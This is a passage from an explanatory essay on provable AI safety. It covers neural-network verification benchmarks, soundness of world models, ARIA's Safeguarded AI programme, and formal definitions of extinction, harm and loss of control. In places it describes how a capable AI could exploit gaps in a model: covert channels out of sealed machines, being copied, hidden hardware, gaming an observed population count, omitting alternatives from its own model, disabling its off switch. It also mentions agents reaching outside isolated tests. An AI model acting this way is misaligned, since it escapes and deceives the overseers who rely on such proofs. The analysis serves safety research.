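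The search usually found a collision course in less than a minute, and replaying it without rounding the inputs confirmed the danger. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they obtained a proof for the system with rounded inputs, though not for the original. The proof took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases.

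For comparison, 150 million random simulations of encounters in which the aircraft were also closing vertically produced only a handful of near-collisions. The own aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of them, whereas the backward search had found a near-collision at 964 feet per second.

Safety can be proved for unlimited time if the network only has to choose among actions already known to be safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts with a *control envelope*, a rule that defines the permitted actions and has its own safety proof, and then checks that the network always obeys the rule. The method proves safety for all time in some scenarios of vertical collision avoidance, and in others it lists the regions that contain counterexamples.

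More recent results come from an annual friendly competition between verification tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools performed on 12 benchmark problems, each with a neural network controlling a simulated system. These four problems illustrate the range:

| System | State variables | Controller | Required behavior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
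| Car behind a braking car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds | All four tools proved it |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 3 hidden layers of 64 neurons | Reach a height band and remain there, within a 5-second horizon | Two tools proved it, one could not decide |
| Aircraft with climb advice | 4 | 9 networks, each with 5 hidden layers of 20 neurons | Avoid a near-collision for 10 seconds | Proofs for some initial climb rates, violations for others |
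| Docking spacecraft | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 256 neurons | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | Undecided |

The aircraft result depends on which pilot actions count as possible. When the aircraft was initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, two tools proved safety for a pilot who always picks the middle of the recommended accelerations, but found a violation for one who always picks the worst.

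The docking problem looks like a false alarm, although nobody has proved that it is. Simulated flights seem stable, but the set computed by one tool "explodes over time". Another tool succeeded after its developers halved the range of initial speeds. For the full sets of starting states, the longest horizon any tool in the competition verified was 20 seconds.

Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same verified, falsified and undecided cases as in 2025, with some faster running times. No controller had more than a thousand neurons, whereas large language models have billions of parameters. Akinwande and colleagues report better results with their own method but still call scalability "the central obstacle".

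### Many variables

Classical Hamilton-Jacobi methods divide the state space into a grid. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points and twelve need 10²⁴. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) concludes that this exponential growth makes the method intractable to use directly in most cases. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still gives it as the reason the classical method works only for systems with few variables. The tools that verified the drone avoid a full grid by propagating simple shapes, which can cause false alarms.

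Systems with special structure can avoid much of this computation. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) splits certain systems into smaller, overlapping parts and computes the reachable sets from those. This adds no approximation error unless there are adversarial disturbances. Alavi and colleagues use *monotonicity*, which means that raising any state variable or input never lowers a later state variable. They also require that if a state is unsafe, every state with higher values is unsafe too. In such a system, checking the corners of a region can be enough to verify everything inside it. Their method certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000.

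A system's size therefore doesn't reliably indicate how hard the proof will be. But ordinary program code is not monotone, since changing a number from 0 to 1 can switch a later action either on or off. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, although the resulting bounds can be too loose to exclude the unsafe set.

### Systems that no general procedure can decide

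A *hybrid automaton* combines a finite set of modes with variables that change continuously in each mode. The modes might be "heater on" and "heater off", with water temperature as the variable. Henzinger and colleagues studied which kinds of hybrid automata allow an algorithm to always decide whether a given state is reachable.

"What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?" gives an algorithm for deciding which states are reachable in *initialized rectangular automata*. In these, each variable changes at a rate within limits set by the current mode, such as a water level rising by 1 to 3 centimeters per second. Whenever a change of mode alters those limits, the variable must restart from a newly assigned value, so it can't carry information across the change.

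Without this restriction, a single stopwatch makes the problem undecidable. A stopwatch is a clock that can pause and resume without resetting, such as a meter that counts the hours the heater has been on. Henzinger and colleagues proved that no algorithm gives the right answer for every automaton with ordinary clocks and one stopwatch. Their proof uses *two-counter machines*, simple programs that only raise, lower and test two whole numbers but can carry out any computation. They showed how to build an automaton that reaches a certain state exactly when a given two-counter machine halts. An algorithm for reachability would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

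This result concerns the whole class of automata. Many automata in it have easy safety proofs, and Ravi and Shyamasundar, in *Approximate Computation of Reach Sets in Hybrid Systems*, respond to undecidability by over-approximating the reachable set with polyhedra. But no such method can prove every safe automaton safe. If every safe automaton in the class had a certificate that one fixed program could check, a computer could search through all certificates while also exploring longer and longer histories. One of the two searches would eventually succeed, which would decide reachability, a problem that is undecidable. So for any such program, some safe automata have no certificate it can check, even though each of them has an invariant.

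## Whether the model covers an open-ended world

A certificate or a bound is a statement about a model. It holds for actual fish or people only if the model allows a counterpart to every history that can really happen.

To make this exact, let α be a rule that assigns to each real situation the model state that describes it. For the fish tank, α takes a glass box containing more than 10²⁷ molecules and returns a temperature in whole degrees, the condition of the fish and the program in the controller. A proof transfers to the world if three conditions hold:

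1. The real starting situation r₀ has α(r₀) in I.
2. Whenever the world can go from a situation r to a situation r′ in one step, M has a step from α(r) to α(r′).
3. Whenever a situation r is really unsafe, α(r) is in U.

Suppose a real history reached an unsafe situation after n steps. By conditions 1 and 2, applying α to each of its situations gives a history in M that begins in I. By condition 3, the state of that history after n steps is in U. But the theorem rules out any such history.

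Condition 2 is the *transfer condition*, and a model that meets it is *sound*. A sound model is in effect an over-approximation of the world, so it can be vague. The fish-tank model has no variable for the temperature of the room, but it allows for both a warm room and a cool one at every step. A program can check that a box contains a mathematically defined set, but it can't check that M contains the world, because nobody has a mathematical description of the world. Evidence for the transfer condition has to come from experiments and scientific theories, which can refute it but never prove it.

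### What one missing step does

Suppose a model describes an AI running on a sealed computer whose only output is text on a screen, read by one operator. A proof shows that no history in this model leads to the release of a deadly pathogen. The transfer condition fails if the real computer has a channel that the model lacks. Security researchers have shown, for example, that software can send data from a computer with no network connection by varying its fan noise. The condition also fails if an employee outside the model copies the AI onto another machine, or if a company starts selling a device that makes DNA from typed instructions.

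Any one of these omissions removes the theorem's support for the conclusion, unless the missing step happens to preserve the invariant. Engineers often dismiss omissions as improbable, which may be reasonable for random faults. It is less reasonable for a capable AI, because a system that searches for plans will tend to find any step that serves its goal, including steps the modelers overlooked.

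A monitor of the kind that Seshia and colleagues suggested can provide some protection if it hands control to a simpler backup system when observations disagree with the model. Skeptics point out that a monitor would be unnecessary if the guarantee were sound. A developer who adds one is relying on a different claim, that either the model is right or the monitor detects the discrepancy while the backup can still act. In one such design, the main controller only has to stay among states from which the backup can recover, so a proof about it only has to cover the next couple of steps. This suits a power station, which operators can shut down. It is harder to say what the backup would be for an AI whose code and inventions are already in use all over the world.

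### A model that omits nothing

The easiest way to satisfy the transfer condition is to allow more steps in the model, but each added step makes it harder to prove that extinction is unreachable. In the extreme case, any state can follow any other. That model is sound for every possible world, but it is useless for proving safety because extinction is one step from the start.

To cover afternoon sun, for example, the owner of the fish tank might change the model so that the water can warm by up to two degrees in any hour, even with the heater off. Starting from 24 degrees, it can then reach 32 in four hours. No program could prevent this because the controller has no way to cool the water. The model may well be correct about a tank in a sunny window, in which case the owner needs a blind to keep the sun out, since a better proof would not stop the water from overheating.

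A model of the whole world that makes no assumptions about what people will do must allow everything they are able to do, which may include releasing an engineered pathogen or starting a nuclear war. If any of these actions could cause extinction, then extinction is reachable in the model even with the AI switched off. Adding detail doesn't help, because a sound model can rule out extinction only if extinction is impossible in the real world.

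One response is to assess only the difference the AI makes. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme, gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Such a guarantee may be worth having, but it doesn't show that extinction is unreachable.

### Incomplete rules and missing measurements

The objection that the world is too complicated to model combines several problems that need different answers. One is that science has no complete set of rules for deducing, say, what a new virus will do in a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, and they chose a bacterium with a stripped-down genome to make this manageable. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, nearly all of them more complicated.

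Advocates of provable safety reply that the fundamental laws are known well enough. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that current particle physics and general relativity account for everything in everyday experience. He excludes extreme conditions, such as those near black holes, and particle energies above about 10¹¹ electron volts. The energies of chemical bonds are far below that limit, at less than 10 electron volts.

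But knowing the laws that govern every atom in a cell doesn't let anyone calculate what the cell will do. Even for the freezing of water, physicists rely on approximations suited to the case, often guided by measurements. Each approximation is another place where the transfer condition can fail, unless somebody proves a limit on its error. Such limits sometimes exist without a complete theory. For instance, conservation of energy limits the work a battery can do, whatever its chemistry. So an exclusion proof doesn't need complete rules if it has reliable bounds on their consequences.

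Missing measurements are a separate difficulty. An exclusion proof can allow for them because it starts from a set of states, so anything unmeasured can range over all its possible values. A forecast of what a person will do might need data as detailed as a brain map. Researchers at Google and Harvard needed about 1.4 petabytes of data to map one cubic millimeter of human brain, roughly a millionth of the whole.

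This stops working when some of the possible values are dangerous. In 2014, US government scientists clearing out a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. A model built the year before would have been wrong if it assumed that every sample was in the two authorized laboratories. A cautious model has to include starting states with unknown stocks of pathogens, and some of those states may be only a few steps from disaster.

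### How fast small errors grow

Even with perfect rules, a small error in the starting state can spoil a forecast. Suppose the error δ grows at a rate proportional to its size, so that dδ/dt = λδ with λ > 0. Then

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt),

where δ₀ is the error at the start. The constant λ is called a *Lyapunov exponent*. If the forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the time T for which it is useful satisfies δ₀e^(λT) = Δ, and therefore

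T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely replaces δ₀ with δ₀/1,000. The new forecast time is

(1/λ) ln(1,000Δ/δ₀) = T + (ln 1,000)/λ ≈ T + 6.9/λ.

If λ is 0.5 per day, the thousandfold better measurement adds about 14 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only 14 more. The formula applies while errors are small, and λ is an average over many starting points. In the atmosphere the gain is probably smaller, because errors in the smallest eddies grow fastest.

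The formula limits forecasts of a system but, as the Lorenz system showed, not necessarily bounds on its behavior. Skeptics doubt that anything as simple as the distance used in the Lorenz proof exists for a large neural network acting among people, and no known quantity of this kind separates the present state of the world from extinction. Rapid error growth can also make a system easier to steer, because an agent that watches it closely can get large effects from small pushes. A sound model has to allow for these effects.

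### Things the model has no variables for

Allowing a model's variables to take more values does not add a variable that is missing. A model of warfare written in 1930 could have allowed for armies of any size and aircraft of any range, but it would have had no variable for nuclear fission, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in 1938.

The transfer condition can still hold for a model with missing variables if the model allows every effect they could have on the variables it contains. In the earlier system x′ = 0.9x + w, for example, the disturbance w can represent the combined effect of everything the model omits. The bound on x holds whatever causes w, including undiscovered causes, as long as w stays between −0.1 and 0.1.

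So unknown inventions do not automatically defeat an exclusion proof, but the proof needs a reason to believe the 0.1. If the variable is the number of living people, the known laws of physics set no limit strict enough to keep that number above zero. This is the most serious of the four difficulties for a proof about extinction, because better measurements and faster computers do not address it, and an AI that does research may create the unknown invention itself.

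Defenders of guaranteed safe AI, which combines a world model, a specification and a verifier, accept much of this. They aim it at domains that science understands well and that chaos does not dominate, and at AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A self-modifying AI may meet that last condition today but not after a rewrite, so the proof would also have to exclude such rewrites.

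### Which objections also reach narrow proofs

Most people who use formal proofs try to prove claims much narrower than the safety of the whole world. Ammann points to HACMS, a US military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Some objections to guaranteed safe AI also apply to proofs like these, which concern particular components, while others apply only to claims about the whole world.

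In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, a long-time maintainer of a popular software-testing tool, supports formal verification but considers many of the claims for it exaggerated. His first complaint is that the numerical parameters of neural networks are "just completely intractable to reason about". Even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Treating computer arithmetic as exact doesn't help, because the proof would then be about a different system from the one that runs.

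This is a good objection to any proof about the inside of a large network, even a proof of a modest property. It does not apply to proofs about the network's output, such as a program it wrote, because the checker doesn't need to examine the parameters. Guaranteed safe AI generally relies on checking outputs.

Hatfield-Dodds replies that the world model only moves the problem, since someone now has to show that it matches reality. He would prefer to work directly on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. Defenders answer that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least lets other people inspect them. That is an advantage, although a written assumption can still be false. How much the objection matters depends on what the model describes. A model of a computer chip or network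 protocol has a good chance of being sound because engineers designed these systems to follow explicit rules, which isn't true of the rest of the world.

The dispute is sharpest over DNA. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that machines for making DNA should come with proofs that they cannot make dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving a sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Another critic argues that one would have to simulate an entire human body for years to find out what a new virus does.

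Defenders answer that a proof could compare each protein encoded by the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, without predicting the illness. If no pair lets the virus in, the virus cannot infect a person. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, a kind of false alarm that over-approximation causes. Defenders admit that the test is too hard at present, but it replaces an impossible simulation with many smaller questions.

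It also replaces the original claim with a weaker one. A sequence that passes might still enable bacteria to produce a toxin, or might destroy a staple crop. Ordinary software has the same gap. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database would require describing every database the program might reach. Omohundro proposes designing infrastructure so that it can be verified, rather than attempting proofs about arbitrary systems. This is sensible for software and hardware that people can replace, but human cells and wheat cannot be redesigned in the same way.

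A proof, whether narrow or broad, can be correct about one machine while the machine in use has a different chip or a back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. Digital signatures can tie a proof to a particular program, but then the hardware that checks the signatures has to be trustworthy. Ammann lists as an open problem how to give people who did not carry out the verification good reason to believe that it applies to the system in question.

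Critics also argued in 2024 that by the time AI was good enough to help, it would be too late to matter. This now looks too pessimistic for writing software, and probably for finding proofs. Ammann cites a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The argument has held up better for world models. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine carefully. For scientific models of things like epidemics and economies, she suggests that the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency. Any inconsistent model is wrong, but checking for consistency would not necessarily reveal that a model had left out something important, such as the sun in a model of a fish tank.

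Finally, some proposals would use AI only to write verified tools, never as an independent agent. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this arrangement is unstable because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and carrying out the answer. He also expects hand-written or verified software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. These objections undermine any argument that the world is safe because everyone will use only verified programs, though they don't make a verified program less reliable.

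### Proofs that rest on physical law

Tegmark and Omohundro try to avoid having to predict the AI. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about their work, Tegmark says that harm should be impossible under the laws of physics, which even a superintelligent adversary cannot break.

A weak aquarium heater illustrates the idea. Suppose it delivers at most 50 watts, and the tank loses 10 watts for every degree the water is warmer than the room. At five degrees above room temperature, the tank loses heat as fast as the heater can supply it. If the room never gets warmer than 25 degrees, water that starts below 30 never rises above 30. The controller can rewrite its entire program without changing this, because the proof relies only on assumptions about the heater, the tank and the room. The proof fails if sunlight reaches the glass or someone installs a larger heater.

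For more complicated tasks, Tegmark wants people to write a specification and a powerful AI to produce a tool and a proof that the tool meets the specification. People would need to trust only the proof checker, without having to understand the tool or the proof. He says a checker for the formal language Metamath takes about 350 lines of Python. If the tool is a neural network, another AI could extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Tegmark and Ziming Liu tried this with a small network trained to add binary numbers. An automated method turned the network into a Python program, and they then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Addition is an unusually favorable case because everyone agrees on the right answer.

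For hardware, Tegmark and Omohundro propose chips that run only under certain conditions, such as in a permitted place, before an expiry date or with continuing authorization from outside. If someone tampers with such a chip, sensors detect it and erase the secret keys the chip needs. A successful proof would rule out unauthorized use of these chips, including by an AI that had rewritten itself.

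Physics supports only part of such a proof. Trying every 256-bit key on a conventional computer would require more energy than the Sun gives off in its lifetime, even if each operation used the theoretical minimum. But this bound applies only to trial and error. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use can't be broken faster, and physics doesn't rule out bribing the person who issues the authorizations.

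The chips also don't prevent harm from permitted uses. An AI on an authorized chip could still give somebody a dangerous idea. The chips don't constrain computers that lack the protections either, and Omohundro takes seriously the possibility that an AI might build its own hardware in a hidden place. His intended end state would require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure. To exclude extinction, the proof would therefore need a premise about every capable computer in the world. Such premises can be false even on a much smaller scale. In 2026, AI agents in supposedly isolated tests reached external computer systems.

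### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has been testing how far these methods can go. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 with a budget of £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA described the original aim as a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The programme was meant to provide quantitative guarantees, like those expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

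ARIA began with the theory, and its *Funded projects* lists 22 teams working on mathematical languages for world models, specifications, neural-network controllers and proof certificates. Together, the teams are meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition of these languages. The languages are supposed to cover systems that mix physical processes, software, chance and uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to. That would make a sound model easier to write, but modellers would still have to work out which channels and inventions to include.

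Nine more teams worked on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of them. One is developing AI to coordinate devices such as electric cars and heat pumps on the power grid, where the lack of safety guarantees has kept operators from adopting similar methods. The other uses probabilistic models to analyze automated business processes.

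ARIA had intended to give £18 million to one organization to develop the machine-learning side of the gatekeeper, but stopped the selection in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that ordinary commercial models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would soon exist anyway. ARIA moved the money to its software tools for modelling and proof.

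In 2026, Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who became technical adviser, and ARIA dropped the planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy grids. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Ammann also writes that a timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers has become less likely. These changes make the gatekeeper less promising as a way of making the world safe, but they have little to do with whether its proofs would have worked.

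Cybersecurity is now the first priority. Dalrymple's leading example was a formally verified firewall to protect the open-internet connections between critical systems such as power grids and air traffic control. The first call, which closed on July 1, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds verified components and £2 million to £3 million to a team that attacks them (Innovate UK Business Connect, *ARIA*, 2026). ARIA had not announced the winners when it opened a further call (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). It reviews applications to the further call every quarter, and teams must back the key security properties with machine-checked proofs and state their assumptions about attackers clearly.

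Results so far are mostly preparatory. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. ARIA has not yet reported a completed toolkit or a verified system in operation. If the firewall succeeds, it will block certain attacks through the connections it protects, provided the assumptions in its proof hold. An AI could still cause harm through other routes.

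## Defining the states to be excluded

To exclude extinction, someone has to write the unsafe set U as a *predicate*, a formula that is true or false of each state in the world model. The obvious first attempt uses a variable N for the number of living humans:

extinct(s) ⇔ N(s) = 0.

This is short enough to look finished, but it leaves open what N counts.

### Counting people

The model first needs a rule for who is human. If frozen embryos count, humanity would not be extinct as long as one freezer of them kept working, even if everyone else had died. If computer simulations of human brains count, an AI could replace everyone with software and still meet the specification. But if the rule requires a particular genome, a thriving population that had edited its own genes would count as extinct. Engineers cannot settle these cases, because they depend on what people want to preserve. A cautious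 author can count no doubtful case as human, though this will cause some false alarms.

The condition N = 0 also identifies extinction late. If the only survivors are 200 people past the age of having children, humanity will die out, but N is still 200. A threshold of several thousand adults would be safer, but a population above any threshold can still be dying out.

A predicate can refer to people or to a record of them. If N is the figure in a population database, an AI could keep it at eight billion after everyone had died. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows both kinds of predicate. Some use quantities that a system can observe directly, such as a label supplied by a person. Others use unobserved or even counterfactual quantities, such as how a group of wise humans would judge an outcome. The observable kind is easier to check, but the AI may be able to change the observation without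 changing the fact. If the thermometer slips out of the fish tank, a proof that its reading stays below 31 degrees doesn't show that the fish are safe. A predicate about the fish themselves avoids this problem, provided that the world model describes how thermometers fail.

### Alive and past saving

Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second toward a wall 30 meters away. It cannot steer, and its brakes take 5 meters per second off its speed every second, so it needs 40 meters to stop. The car has no damage yet, but it will hit the wall. *Inevitable collision states* gives this idea its name in robotics: a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) writes the set with quantifiers:

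{x : for every feasible path from x, some point on the path is forbidden}.

*The region of inevitable collision* points out that the set grows with the square of the speed. At 10 meters per second, the car needs only 10 meters to stop.

Suppose an AI releases a substance that makes everyone permanently sterile. The next morning the human population, N, is still eight billion, and it stays above zero for about a century. Like the overheated fish, these people are in a state of no return, but a guarantee that N will not reach zero within ten years would not exclude that state.

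The remedy is to enlarge the unsafe set by working backwards:

1. Begin with D₀, the set of extinct states.
2. Form Dₖ₊₁ by adding to Dₖ every state from which, whatever people do, at least one possible next state is in Dₖ.
3. Repeat until a round adds nothing new.

In a finite model, the final set contains exactly the states from which people have no way of acting that guarantees survival. It includes states from which they might survive by luck.

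This calculation uses the steps of the world model, so errors in the model carry over to the result. On a wet road the same brakes might slow the car by only 4 meters per second each second, and it would need 50 meters to stop. At a distance of 45 meters, the car would then be classified as safe in the model even though it could not stop in time. Likewise, the sterile population is past saving only if nobody can find a cure in time or raise children from frozen embryos, which is a medical question that can't be settled from the specification alone.

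Adding impossible steps to a model was harmless earlier, because it could only enlarge the reachable set. But adding an impossible rescue, such as a cure that nobody could develop, removes the sterile population from the unsafe set and makes the theorem easier to prove. A sound calculation has to include everything the AI and nature might do, but only rescues that people could actually carry out.

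The set of states to exclude is hard to compute even for robots. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most approximations are either overly conservative or give no proper guarantee, and that ensuring safety forever is impossible in general.

### Return to what?

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of theorems about the limits of AI, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) define a *catastrophic outcome* more broadly, as any state from which a system cannot return to its desired states. If the system is humanity and the desired states are those in which people govern themselves, permanent rule by an AI is a catastrophe even if nobody dies.

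The definition leaves the choice of desired set open, and what counts as a catastrophe depends largely on that choice. If the set requires living dodos, the catastrophe happened centuries ago, unless someone can bring them back. If it requires only that people are alive, extinction is the only catastrophe. The sterile population is then hard to classify, because its members have not left the desired set and it is unclear what returning would mean for them.

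*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) separates these cases in an environmental management framework. A *trench* is a state from which no management can return the system to the desirable region. An *abyss* is a state outside the trenches from which the system can reach the desirable region only a finite number of times. An abyss is *sunny* if it lies in the desirable region. If "desirable" means that people are alive, extinction is a trench and the sterile population is in a sunny abyss. Both belong in the unsafe set. A war from which people can recover permanently is neither a trench nor an abyss, however bad it is.

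### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

A specification can list what is forbidden or what is permitted. The DNA-making machines that Tegmark and Omohundro want to prove safe could work either way. The simplest version would check each order against a list of known pathogens. It would accept an order for a newly designed dangerous virus, because the virus would not be on the list.

A second machine might make only sequences that a regulator has approved. It would not make the new virus, but it also would not make a new vaccine against that virus until the regulator had approved the vaccine's sequence.

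A forbidden list works only if it contains everything dangerous, and checking its entries can't reveal what is missing. A permitted list is better for a safety proof because reviewers can check each entry, though they must also consider combinations, since someone could join two harmless pieces of DNA into a harmful one. However, a permitted list hinders research, which consists largely of things that nobody has approved yet. It likewise hinders a self-modifying AI that writes a program not on the list.

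The predicate N = 0 specifies only the outcome, so excluding it rules out every route to extinction, including those that nobody has thought of. But the verifier must then work out which actions lead to extinction. The first DNA machine can compare sequences without any knowledge of biology, whereas a proof about N needs a world model that connects each sequence to its effect on people.

### Air, food and other stand-ins

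A specification could instead protect the conditions people need to live. It might require at least 19.5% oxygen in the air everywhere, temperatures within a survivable range, food supplies of 2,100 kilocalories per person per day, and concentrations of dangerous pathogens below some limit. People can measure all four without defining human flourishing.

Environmental policy already uses conditions of this kind. *Planetary boundaries* are limits on quantities such as greenhouse gases, meant to keep the Earth in a state like that of the Holocene, the mild period since the last ice age. According to *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024), they together define a "safe operating space" for human society, and Switzerland regularly monitors its environmental footprint against them. The economist Kate Raworth objected that these limits leave out justice and added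 *social foundations*, minimum standards for human life. The example that Kittel and colleagues analyze uses one condition of each kind, a maximum for carbon in the atmosphere and a minimum for economic output. If it used only the carbon limit, a ruined economy with low emissions would count as acceptable.

The gap is wider for extinction. An empty planet with clean air, mild weather and full granaries meets all four conditions above. So does a planet of sterile people, or one where an AI keeps everyone in cells with clean air. The conditions are necessary for survival, but a proof needs sufficient ones. Closing the gap would require proving in the world model that N stays above zero as long as the conditions hold. That proof would need a model of disease, violence and reproduction, and the stand-ins were supposed to make much of that modelling unnecessary.

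Stand-ins can also be too strict. Kittel and colleagues describe *lakes*, states in which people can stay in the desirable region forever through constant effort. From a lake, people can also reach a *shelter*, where they would be safe without effort, but only by temporarily leaving the desirable region. Under a specification that forbids ever leaving that region, people cannot reach the shelter and must depend on management that never fails.

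Dalrymple, who led the Safeguarded AI programme, has instead suggested requiring an AI to leave certain boundaries intact. Such a boundary can be described mathematically as a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables through which all influence between the inside and the outside of something must pass. A person's skin is a rough example. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes Dalrymple as saying that this approach needs little ethics and would protect people from violence and pandemics, though not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

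The proposal would rule out the sterilizing substance because it has to enter the body, but an AI could still starve people by destroying every harvest, without crossing anyone's skin. Adding boundaries around farms and ecosystems would help, but somebody would have to decide which ones to include. The same page contains the objection that no finitely specified set of rules would ensure existential safety. This is too strong as a claim about extinction, since "never reach N = 0" is one short rule. It is more plausible as a claim about rules that an AI could apply without predicting the consequences of its actions.

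### Formal definitions of harm

A specification might also forbid the AI to cause harm, which requires formal definitions of both harm and causation.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as doing nothing. If u measures how well off a person is, the harm is the expected value of

max(0, u(default outcome) − u(actual outcome)).

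Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 also has an 80% survival rate, but it kills the other 20%. Half of those it kills would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1, compared with 0 for Treatment 1. Calculating this harm requires a causal model as well as survival statistics, although Richens and colleagues also describe how to bound the harm when the model is unknown.

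The simple comparison fails when a second disaster would have followed the first. Suppose an AI kills everyone on Monday and an unstoppable asteroid would have done so on Tuesday. If u depends only on whether people are alive on Wednesday, the AI counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues offer a more elaborate measure for such cases. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, solve the problem with a notion of causation that lets us hold some facts fixed at their actual values. The asteroid killed nobody, because nobody was left. With that fact held fixed, people would have lived if the AI had not acted, so the AI caused their deaths.

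In their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for that person than a *default utility*, a baseline for what counts as normal.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in countries where they don't. The choice matters more for an AI that could have deflected the asteroid and did nothing. Under the definition, a failure to act can be a cause, so the AI's inaction was harmful if the default is that people survive, but harmless if the default is that the asteroid hits.

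The verdict also depends on which alternatives the model contains. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a fence, injuring its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse crash. The manufacturer's model has two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing. In that model, the car harmed Bob but did not *strictly* harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob says he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes alerting him as a third option, the car strictly harmed him. An AI that wrote its own world model could make its actions look justified by leaving out better alternatives.

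Deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice because the models will be small, but a model of an AI's effects on all of humanity would be large. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls a definition of this kind an appealing starting point but says that using it in a complex world model would be a challenge.

An absolute ban on harm may leave an AI with nothing it can do because, as D'Alessandro observes in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, every action influences many later events, some of which can be expected to involve harm. He also argues that AIs governed by standard versions of deontology, the family of moral theories based on duties and prohibitions, need not be especially safe, even though many of these theories have strong principles against harm. A ban on harm can fail to rule out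 extinction, since a gradual fall in births could end humanity without making any particular person worse off than they would have been by default.

### Alive but not in control

A specification that excludes only extinction permits futures in which humanity survives but is trapped, including one in which an AI makes every important decision and nobody can ever switch it off. D'Alessandro treats such a locked-in dystopia as irreversible, like extinction. A car that cannot reverse is trapped in a similar way once it has driven into a dead-end alley. It is not in an inevitable collision state, as *The region of inevitable collision* notes, because it can still avoid a collision by stopping.

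Loss of control is a natural addition to the unsafe set, but it has no agreed definition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two official ones. The European Union's Code of Practice refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition in the International AI Safety Report requires AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares many more definitions and finds them too diverse to yield a clear, common one.

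A formula like the earlier ones might count people as in control if some sequence of human actions leads to a state in which the AI is off. By this test, people lose control when an AI disables its off switch. The test misses what *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because of competitive pressure or strong trust in the AI. The switch may still work, but nobody will press it because hospitals and power stations depend on the system. Control also comes in degrees, so a predicate has to set a threshold. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one, as when a government lets software run the traffic lights but can still replace the software.

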